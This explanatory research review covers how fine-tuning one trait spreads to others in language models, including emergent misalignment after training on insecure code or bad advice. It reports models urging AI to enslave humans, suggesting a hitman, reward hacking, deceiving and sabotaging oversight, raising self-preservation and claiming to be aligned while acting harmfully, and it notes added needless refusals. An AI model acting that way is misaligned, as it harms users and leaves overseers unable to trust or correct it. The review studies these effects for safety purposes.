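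Supervised fine-tuning on agreeableness, or on caring about the user, did not measurably raise the trait in either chat model, perhaps because both already scored high. Hunter and colleagues excluded these runs from their results, which therefore describe the effects of undesirable and unusual traits better than those of ordinary kindness.

### Changes that follow any training

The second row of the table, labeled drift by Hunter and colleagues, shows a forecast of spillover that uses no information about the trained trait. To forecast how spitefulness training affects sycophancy, for example, it averages the effects that training each of the other traits had on sycophancy. This average scored .58, far above the human forecast.

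In Qwen3.5-9B, the average training run lowered caring about the user by 0.99 standard units, raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. These changes had a correlation of .88 with the differences between the chat model and its base version. Post-training had made the model more caring and more likely to refuse, and further training on almost anything partly reversed this. Three training sets that targeted no trait moved the model in similar directions but less far.

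Researchers can easily mistake drift for a link between traits. If a chat model cares less about users after being trained to be spiteful, the reason could be that spiteful people are uncaring, but the model might have changed the same way after training on another trait, such as aesthetics or risk-taking. Researchers need to subtract the drift before they attribute a change to the trained trait.

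Hunter and colleagues scored the human forecast against the raw effects, which include drift. If the human and drift forecasts are unrelated, removing the drift would raise the human forecast's score to about

.32 / √(1 − .58²) = .39.

Human correlations would still be a rough guide, but a somewhat better one than .32 suggests.

Training examples also carry traits of whoever wrote them. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained copies of a Llama model on ordinary answers from three other models, without targeting any trait. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of .90 for Qwen3-8B, .71 for GPT-4.1-mini and .38 for Nemotron, the last no better than chance. This also makes the table's best forecast harder to interpret, because all three models learned each trait from the same 50 answers. Their agreement at .71 may partly reflect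 incidental features of those answers rather than shared associations between traits.

On average across the three models, training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness by 0.52. The human forecast had the opposite sign each time. These links appear to be invented, but drift alone raised harmful compliance by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the true effect of cooperation training on compliance may be much smaller. Training on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a harmless-looking trait on a worrying one, but there is no human correlation in psychology to compare it with.

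### Effects that run one way

Training on spitefulness raised harmful compliance by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. But training on narcissism, power-seeking or acquiring resources hardly changed spitefulness (−0.05, +0.12 and −0.17). Likewise, training on Honesty-Humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism left Honesty-Humility almost unchanged (−0.08). In people, the Dark Triad as a whole correlates strongly and negatively with Honesty-Humility (−.73 in *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality*).

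Part of the general asymmetry could come from drift. If caring about the user and claiming sentience were unlinked in Qwen3.5-9B, drift alone would still lower caring by about 1 when the model was trained to claim sentience, and raise claims of sentience by about 0.7 when it was trained to care. This might help explain why reverse effects predicted the results of supervised fine-tuning so badly, though they did better for GRPO.

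The asymmetry is also evidence against a simple picture of how models store traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a method for finding a trait's "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal activity much like the trait directions that Geng and colleagues calculated. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes the method, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a version of it to 240 traits.

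If training simply pushed a model a distance s along the direction for trait A, its position along the direction for trait B would change by

s × cosine of the angle between the two directions.

The angle between A and B is the same whichever one is trained, so equal pushes would produce equal spillover both ways, but training evidently does something more complicated. Hunter and colleagues compared the internal changes in 24 fine-tuned versions of an earlier Qwen base model and found that every pair of changes pointed at least slightly the same way, even for traits with opposite effects on behavior. About half the length of each change lay along a single direction that all 24 shared. After that direction was removed, the changes for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

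### Three groups of traits

Another way to compare models with people is to treat the altered models as a population. Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits across the 73 to 89 trained or prompted versions of each model. Three factors appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variance.

The first factor grouped narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. On the second factor, agreeableness and caring about the user loaded in the opposite direction from punitiveness and, more weakly, spitefulness. The third factor grouped Honesty-Humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

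These groups partly resemble human ones, but narcissism and Honesty-Humility fall on separate factors here, whereas in people they are close to opposites. Wanting power and wishing others harm also fall on separate factors, so the models don't have a single dimension running from good to evil. The method of analysis forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so they may be less separate than they look. The population is also artificial, since the researchers chose which traits to push and how often.

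### Training models on dark questionnaires

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, compared fine-tuned models with people. They gave 318 people recruited online a Dark Triad questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas and chances to lie for gain, among other tasks. They then fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, separately on each of eight small sets of questionnaire answers, producing 56 fine-tuned models.

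Each training example was a question about how the model would respond to a statement from a published scale, such as "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught", followed by the most Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic answer. Each trait had its own set of examples, and the Machiavellian set had only 36 statements. A fourth "dark" set combined these three, and four "light" sets contained the opposite answers.

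The table shows the models' average scores on a different Dark Triad questionnaire, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the change from the original models in brackets.

| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
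| All three | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

All four kinds of dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, but so did the original models. Every training set raised psychopathy more than any other trait, and Machiavellian training raised it more than psychopathic training did. The models seem to have become generally dark, with only slight effects specific to the trait they were trained on.

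Dark traits are more distinct in people than in the models. *The dark cube* reports correlations of .35 to .51 between them, or about .48 to .70 after correction for measurement error. Someone one standard deviation higher on one dark trait would therefore be about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher on another. In the models, the untrained dark traits moved 0.56 to 1.15 times as far as the trained one, averaging 0.90. The scales in *The dark cube* have similar spreads, so the human and model figures are roughly comparable, and they suggest that the models amplify the correlations between dark traits.

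The training itself may have caused some of the merging. The narcissism set includes "I find it easy to manipulate people", which could just as well come from a Machiavellianism scale. The psychopathy set trains the model to deny that it always plans its week or never misses appointments, so it teaches carelessness along with callousness. Lulla and colleagues also told the models to simulate personality profiles for research, which could have led them to play a generally dark character.

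In the study by Lulla and colleagues, the models broadly resembled people with dark traits. Their empathy scores fell, they approved of more harm and they told more self-serving lies. The researchers conclude that the models closely mirrored human antisocial profiles, but they compared group averages, not correlations between traits across the models, and the models often differed from people in the details.

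One example is pleasure at other people's suffering, which Lulla and colleagues call the central deficit connecting the dark traits. Lower scores on their measure mean more pleasure. In people, it was most closely tied to psychopathy (a weight of −.31), followed by Machiavellianism (−.20) and narcissism (−.16). In the models, Machiavellian training had the largest effect, cutting the score from 4.64 to 2.39, while psychopathic training cut it to 2.89. The evidence that this deficit is central is weak even in people, because the network analysis meant to confirm it ranked a lack of sympathy as more central.

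People and models also differ on the moral dilemmas. Half of the dilemmas offered a greater good in return for harming someone, and the other half involved harm that no common moral theory would justify. Machiavellian people approved of more harm in the first kind (a weight of .13) but hardly any more in the second (.01). Machiavellian models approved of harm in 71% of the first kind, almost the same as psychopathic models (71%) and narcissistic ones (68%). They stood out more in the second kind, where they approved 54% of the time, compared with 50% for psychopathic models and 40% for narcissistic ones.

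The apparent match between models and people on narcissism is weak evidence. Models trained to be narcissistic lied most and scored higher than the original models on understanding other people's feelings, and both tendencies also predicted narcissism in people. But the equation for people that included these two predictors had a cross-validated R² of −.09, so it predicted new people's narcissism worse than guessing the average would.

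### Separate controls for the Big Five

*Persona Cartography* (2026) tried to change one Big Five trait at a time in six models while holding the other four constant. The researchers trained ten adapters, small sets of changes that can be added to a model's weights, one to raise and one to lower each trait. The training instructions described a character that was high or low on one trait and did not vary on the other four. For each question, another model wrote one answer to imitate and one to avoid, which came from the opposite end of the trait.

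In Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers ran their full set of tests, each adapter changed its target trait most but also changed the others. This may be because the model that wrote the training examples already associated the traits with each other. Across the six models, the adapters' effects were roughly additive, so combining one for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion produced a character with both traits.

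A control adapter, trained on a character meant to stay neutral on all five traits, also changed how often Llama-3.1-8B wrongly apologised after a user's mistaken objection. The change was almost as large as with the high-agreeableness adapter. As with drift, some of the apparent effect of agreeableness may come from the training procedure.

The researchers also looked for traits without starting from human categories. They generated 2,500 long conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, had the model answer a 72-item questionnaire after each, and ran a factor analysis. The four factors were tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care not to overstate what it knows). None of them separates good characters from bad. But factor analysis can only find dimensions on which the conversations differ, and an ordinary chat model probably varies much more in tone than in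 malice.

Training one adapter to raise initiative made the model less cautious, and so did training another to lower it. If a simple link between initiative and caution explained these changes, caution would have risen in one case and fallen in the other. The cause is more likely something the two training runs had in common.

Training Llama-3.1-8B to be less agreeable made it comply with more harmful requests. In the French quiz-show study, by contrast, more agreeable people gave stronger electric shocks. But a host was pressing them to continue, whereas chat models have had extensive training to refuse harmful requests. The description of agreeableness used in training also combined trust and compliance, which should make a model obey, with altruism, which should make it refuse to hurt anyone. Altruism seems to have mattered more in Llama.

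By contrast, Hunter and colleagues found that training on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests. The effect of training a model to be nice on its safety may therefore depend on whether the examples show concern for the people affected or willingness to go along with a request.

Training for high agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised to get past its refusals, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Adding the high-conscientiousness adapter kept most of the safety gain with little increase in needless refusals, although conscientiousness alone had not made the model safer.

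## Why can training on flawed work make a model malicious?

The leading explanation is that flawed work is evidence about the character who produced it. Someone who puts a security hole in every program, unasked and without comment, is more likely to be a saboteur than a careless programmer. A model could therefore become malicious after training on bad code, even without any link between carelessness and malice. But the resulting malice often resembles a fictional villain's more than a real saboteur's, and simpler explanations account for part of the evidence.

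### The insecure code experiment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad output. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security hole and no warning or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

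The model also changed in conversations unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

In control experiments, neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests produced the effect. In the most informative control, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in the training examples had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. That model did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Since the code was the same, Betley and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal.

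### Bad advice and cheating

Other kinds of bad work have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write thousands of questions on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They counted a trained model's answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly could rob a bank.

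Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This fits the idea that intent matters, because a plausible falsehood looks more like deception than an absurd one. But training on obvious errors also produced more absurd answers, which the scoring did not count as misaligned.

The OpenAI researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. It became misaligned even though it had no malicious text to imitate, only a score for each of its own answers. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

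Training a model to reward hack, or exploit loopholes in how a task is scored, can also lead to broader misbehavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taylor and colleagues showed this in 2025 with reward hacking on harmless tasks, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues showed it the same year in the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained GPT-4o and o3-mini to cheat on real coding problems. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but both became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This pattern of dishonesty without general malice is closer to what cheating would suggest about a person.

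### What sort of character would write this?

According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, pre-training leaves a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each later training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking a similar question: what sort of person would excel at this task, and how would that person behave elsewhere?

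Bayes' rule shows how such an inference could work. Suppose a model starts with a 79% chance that the Assistant is careful, a 20% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. The careful character makes a flaw in 0.5% of tasks, the careless one in 15% and the malicious one in 60%. All these numbers are invented. After n flawed tasks in a row, the probability of each character is proportional to

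starting chance × (chance of a flaw per task)ⁿ.

| Flawed tasks in a row | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 55% | 44% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 24% | 76% |

After one flaw, carelessness is five times as likely as malice (.20 × .15 = .030, against .01 × .60 = .006). Each further flaw multiplies the odds of malice against carelessness by 4 (.60 / .15), so after three flaws in a row, malice is 3.2 times as likely as carelessness. The insecure code data contained 6,000 flawed answers and no good ones, a record that a careless programmer would almost never produce.

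This calculation doesn't assume that careless people tend to be malicious. If the two traits were independent, so that 1% of careless people were also malicious, the ratio after three flaws would still be 3.2. Emergent misalignment alone is therefore not evidence that a model has invented a link between carelessness and malice, or amplified the weak one that exists in humans.

If only some of the work is flawed, the same numbers imply that each good answer multiplies the odds of malice against carelessness by .40 / .85, or .47, while each flawed answer raises them. These effects cancel out when about 35% of the tasks contain flaws. Above that share, the evidence favors malice. Between about 4% and 35% it favors carelessness, and below 4% it favors the careful character. A model that learned in this way from a realistic number of honest mistakes would therefore become careless, not malicious.

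Experiments with mixed data fit the calculation only loosely. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in models trained on code once 75% of the examples were insecure, and in models trained on health advice once 25% of it was wrong. Smaller shares of bad examples produced no measurable misalignment, as expected from the calculation, but the threshold depends on the subject.

The conclusion also depends on which characters we consider. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that the author has a harmless reason to write flawed code, such as preparing exercises for students, and does so in every task. This character becomes more likely than the malicious one after five flaws. After enough flaws, the most likely character is always the one that produces flaws most reliably, however unlikely it was at the start. Researchers created the insecure code for safety experiments, so the people behind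 it did have a harmless purpose. Marks and colleagues suggest malicious, subversive and sarcastic characters as explanations for such code, but don't mention a careless character or a harmless purpose.

Bayes' rule is only an analogy for training, which adjusts a model's weights to make the training examples more likely without explicitly calculating these probabilities. The Bayesian example shows that a sensible reader could infer malice from flawed work, but not that models become malicious in the same way.

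### Where stereotypes come in

Even if 6,000 security holes are good evidence of sabotage, they are poor evidence that the saboteur admires Hitler or wants AI to rule over people. A real programmer who plants security holes might want money or revenge. A model that generalizes from sabotage to malice of every kind must also associate the two, and that association may come from a stereotype.

One of Betley and colleagues' experiments supports this. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. It often chose numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. GPT-4o became misaligned, mainly when questions were formatted like the training data. The association between 666 and evil comes from culture, not from how people who write that number tend to behave. However, the sequences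 could also have carried less obvious traces of the model that wrote them. Domingues and colleagues cite other studies in which training on unusual aesthetic preferences or scatological answers produced emergent misalignment, though neither is an obvious sign of wanting to harm anyone.

Evidence from inside the model also points to fictional and notorious characters. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many features, to find what changed in GPT-4o during training. They then strengthened or weakened individual features to see how the answers changed. Strengthening the feature with the most influence on misalignment, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

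To interpret this feature, the researchers looked for the texts that activated it most, which were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen laughing about their wartime attacks, a scheming character in Harry Potter fan fiction and a man boasting about a system for seducing women. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model's answers read like those of a comically evil character. Several of the other influential features responded to sarcasm and satirical bad advice, which fits the sarcastic character on Marks and colleagues' list.

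The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad. By the invented numbers above, a careless author explains such data better than a malicious one, so the model may infer malice too readily. But another model had made those examples bad on purpose, so each one may have looked deliberate.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigated where such features come from. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the answers misaligned. They identified features that could cause misalignment on their own, then searched a million web pages for the text that activated 23 of these features most. The pages often contained villains, domination and control, or mockery. The researchers had no access to the models'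 training data, so these pages only resemble what the models probably learned from.

Training on these pages did not reliably make the models malicious. The researchers first used a model to tidy up the pages and add suitable questions, while keeping the human-written content and tone. The highest misalignment rate from this version was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Under the same settings, questions and answers based on random pages led to 4.0% misalignment.

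The villain material therefore contributed to the effect only when it was written as a chatbot's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already learned the villain character in pre-training, and that fine-tuning attaches this character to the Assistant's role. If so, a story about a villain gives no evidence that the Assistant is one. Their results don't show that villain stories created the features. Testing that would require adding such stories to the pre-training data or removing them.

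### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If fine-tuning installed a single malicious character, the model should describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and also had it read descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and say which it resembled more.

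| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Harmful security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Harmful legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row "coherent personas" and the other three "inverted personas". The same split appeared when a model had to pick its own answer from a pair. The model trained on risky financial advice correctly picked 99% of its very harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code picked 14% of its very harmful answers and 97% of its harmless ones.

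The persona account can explain both patterns, so they are a weak test of it. An openly malicious character would admit to being misaligned, while a deceitful character, or a careless one that means well, would deny it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior but not those behind self-description. In an early analysis of the models' internals, the directions for harmful behavior and self-description were almost unrelated. Asking these models about their character would have missed three of the six harmful ones.

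### Does changing the apparent intent prevent it?

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples, such as a request for insecure code, that makes the bad output acceptable. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

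Inoculation tests the inference account because it keeps the flaw but changes what the flaw implies. In the Bayes example, suppose the user asks for insecure code and all three characters are equally likely to provide it. The flaw then carries no information about character, so the probabilities stay at 79%, 20% and 1% however many examples follow. If the inference account is right, inoculation should prevent broad misalignment, and on standard tests it does.

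But the misalignment can return. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against three datasets: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but became broadly misaligned when the inoculation prompt was present. Prompts that merely resembled it had the same effect, including innocent ones and some with the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned after training on code that users had requested for educational purposes, but only when the new questions contained similar cues, an effect the original control experiment had not detected.

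A model that had learned only to follow instructions should not turn malicious when given a prompt that means the opposite. These results suggest that training can also tie the bad behavior to the surface of the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this with the finding that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they produced internal activity more like that under the inoculation prompt. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

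Marks and colleagues' account is compatible with such results because it doesn't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character in every context. That makes the account harder to refute but less useful for predicting which cues will matter. The conditional effect was weaker, though still present, when models learned from their own answers or when training examples included reasoning.

Cues also matter when developers mix bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to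 ordinary questions were misaligned. When they asked for answers formatted as code, 25% were misaligned.

This also casts doubt on whether some repairs are complete. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal scores with 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that code-related cues could still make models misaligned after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

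### Rival explanations

Several explanations don't involve the model inferring anything about character. Domingues and colleagues point out that these explanations make competing predictions but are based on different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways, so a single rate doesn't help much either.

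*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the fine-tuned model has lost its inhibitions and moved back towards the text predictor it was before post-training. Similarly, Hunter and colleagues found that further training of almost any kind undid part of a model's post-training. Vetter and colleagues also found some support for this explanation. Harmful training weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant, and strengthening one such feature in Llama cut misaligned answers from 23% to 2%.

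Lost inhibitions can't be the whole explanation, though. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pre-trained, so it had no chatbot training to undo. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the ordinary one.

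Another explanation is that the test questions resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions drew more evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They argue that the effect differs from a change of persona, and they found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one model to another. This conflicts with work by Soligo and colleagues, cited by Weckauff and colleagues, which found that different harmful datasets led to similar internal representations.

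*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a similar gradient. Training OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%. The increase was largest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, and smaller on questions about the model's worldview and everyday relationships.

Similarity to the training examples explains well where the bad behavior appears. It explains less clearly why training on bad car advice would lead a model to suggest bank robbery rather than give bad advice about money. The two accounts are compatible, because a model could adopt a character most strongly in situations that resemble the ones in which it learned that character.

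Another possible explanation is that general malice is easier to learn than a narrow fault. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a study which found that a generally misaligned solution fitted narrow harmful data better than a narrowly misaligned one. A model that gives bad advice only about cars has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to cars. This may be why training favors a malicious character the model can already produce. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about who wrote the examples.

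### How could an experiment separate carelessness from sabotage?

Most of the training data in these experiments was wrong on purpose. To test whether models link honest carelessness to malice, researchers would need two datasets with the same tasks and security holes but different signs of intent. The careless code could also have misspelled comments, untidy names and missing tests, while the sabotaged code would be neat except for the security hole. Training on a third dataset of sloppy but secure code would show the effect of untidiness alone.

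The same model should write all three, because training also passes on traits of whoever wrote the examples. Researchers would also have to vary the share of flawed tasks, since flaws in every task suggest sabotage no matter how sloppy the code looks. They would need to measure carelessness and malice separately, on questions far from programming, with and without cues from the training data. The explanations predict different results.

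| Explanation | After careless code | After sabotaged code |
|---|---|---|
| Sound inference about character | More careless, little more malicious | More malicious |
| Stereotype that careless people are malicious | More careless and more malicious | More malicious |
| Lost inhibitions, or similarity to the training data | Similar malice in both cases | Similar malice in both cases |

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mistakes people made naturally, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software projects and about 5,000 poor answers to math questions. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. We would expect both results if models draw sound conclusions from honest errors.

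This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Error-free human-written data sometimes caused the same mixture of incoherence and apparent misalignment. This could begin within 5 to 10 training steps, so the models that stayed coherent may have learned little from the mistakes. Vetter and colleagues' human-written pages about villains also failed to make models coherently malicious. The lack of malice after training on human errors may therefore have more to do with the text being human-written than with the writers' honest intentions.

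In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed the character who answered them. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on answers from an evil character, a sycophantic one and one that confidently made things up. The wrong advice from Wang and colleagues' study caused almost no misalignment in these models, and the evil answers caused far more. The wrong advice mainly led the models to make more errors, and it lowered their scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil answers did not.

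Of the three characters, the one that made things up is the closest to being careless. Models trained on its answers in one subject also made up facts in others. But a person who confidently makes up answers is already somewhat deceptive, not just careless.

Forecasts of misalignment provide indirect evidence that apparent intent matters. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues had an AI system read each dataset before training and rate how coherently and deliberately it pushed towards each of 16 kinds of misbehavior. A dataset's highest rating correlated at .79 with how many of these kinds increased after training, as measured by multiple-choice tests. But the rating combines deliberateness with coherence, so a dataset that repeats one honest mistake might also score high.

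## What does this mean for aligning models through their character?

Training good traits into a model can improve its behavior in areas the training didn't cover, so character is a useful way to make models safe. But a trait that sounds good can bring harmful ones with it, as warmth sometimes does, and reinforcement learning may link traits that don't go together in people. So developers have to measure what else changes when they train a trait.

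### Why developers rely on trait links

Persona-based alignment means making a model safe by training it to have a particular kind of character and relying on that character in new situations. Developers can train a model in only some of the situations it will meet, and some faults are hard to correct directly. Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in its tasks. To train a model never to do this, developers would need tasks without loopholes, which are hard to design. If honest characters seldom exploit loopholes, developers could instead train honesty where they can check it and expect less cheating elsewhere.

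Stories in the training text can also shape the character. Marks and colleagues point out that many fictional AIs are bad role models and recommend adding stories about admirable ones. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which extra descriptions of well-behaved AIs made the chatbot behave better, and extra descriptions of badly behaved AIs made it behave worse.

If models exaggerate trait links, good traits may spread further in them than in people, but so may bad ones. The benefit and the harm need not be equal. Suppose a model's inclination to do harm follows a bell curve across situations, and the model causes serious harm when that inclination is more than three standard deviations above its starting average, which happens in 135 of every 100,000 situations. Suppose training then makes the model two standard deviations more careful or more careless, and this shifts its average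 inclination to do harm in proportion to the strength of the link between carelessness and that inclination.

| Strength of the link | Harmful cases per 100,000 after training carefulness | After training carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 135 |
| .30, as in people | 16 | 820 |
| .60, twice as strong | 1 | 3,593 |

Doubling the link prevents about 15 more harmful cases when training goes well, but adds almost 2,800 when it goes badly. When a model already rarely does harm, training can add far more harmful cases than it can prevent. With these invented numbers, the stronger link is worth having only if fewer than one training run in about 190 goes wrong.

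Strong links between traits also remove a safeguard. In *The importance of AI character* (2026), MacAskill and Davidson suggest aiming for several independent safety traits, such as honesty, short-sightedness about goals and deference to humans, so that a failure in one need not be catastrophic. If each of three traits has a 10% chance of failing, all three fail 0.1% of the time when they are independent and 10% of the time when they are perfectly linked. Wanting good traits to spread therefore conflicts with wanting each trait to protect against the failure of the others.

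### Can good behavior spread?

The main test of the good direction is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). It covers fifteen chosen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in twelve areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own scoring guide. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and includes a plan for stopping if something fails.

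The researchers then gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The new conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, while the other model had only the standard data. In another run, the 5% was all health conversations, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects.

| Training conversations | Tests with a better score | Significant improvements | Significant declines | Average gain in percentage points |
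|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve areas | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Health only | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 |

The health-only model cheated much less on impossible coding tasks, raising its score for avoiding cheating from .14 to .40. It also became less deceptive in its written reasoning. Its improvement on the general misalignment test, from .84 to .88, could be due to chance. A model trained on every area except health and science improved on health tests too.

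The best control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The model rewarded for beneficial behavior improved on seven of ten representative tests, while the control did not clearly improve on any. Training on conversations about difficult situations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, which depended on rewarding beneficial behavior.

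Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the beneficial model did better only because it refused more. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when they compared only questions that both models answered, the beneficial model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model may also have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of these, but its average gain on all 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups of tests may differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to expect smaller benefits in ordinary use.

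These results are good evidence that behavior learned in one subject area carries over to others. They are weaker evidence that training one trait strengthens another, because the researchers trained many traits at once. If a model learns to be truthful about medicine and is then truthful about code, the same trait has carried over to a new subject area. To test the links between traits, researchers would have to reward truthfulness alone and see whether fairness or caution also improved.

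Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment tests were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of .107. Training could still improve scores on most of the tests, perhaps because several of the fifteen traits closely resemble what the tests measure. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a deception test and a test of cheating in code may both depend on honesty.

The training also made good behavior harder to undo. Prompting the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health tests from .395 to .144, and the beneficial model's from .455 to .336. Both responded equally well to a prompt for careful guidance. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the beneficial model's general misalignment score by .08, compared with .36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. This last comparison can't separate the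 effect of beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

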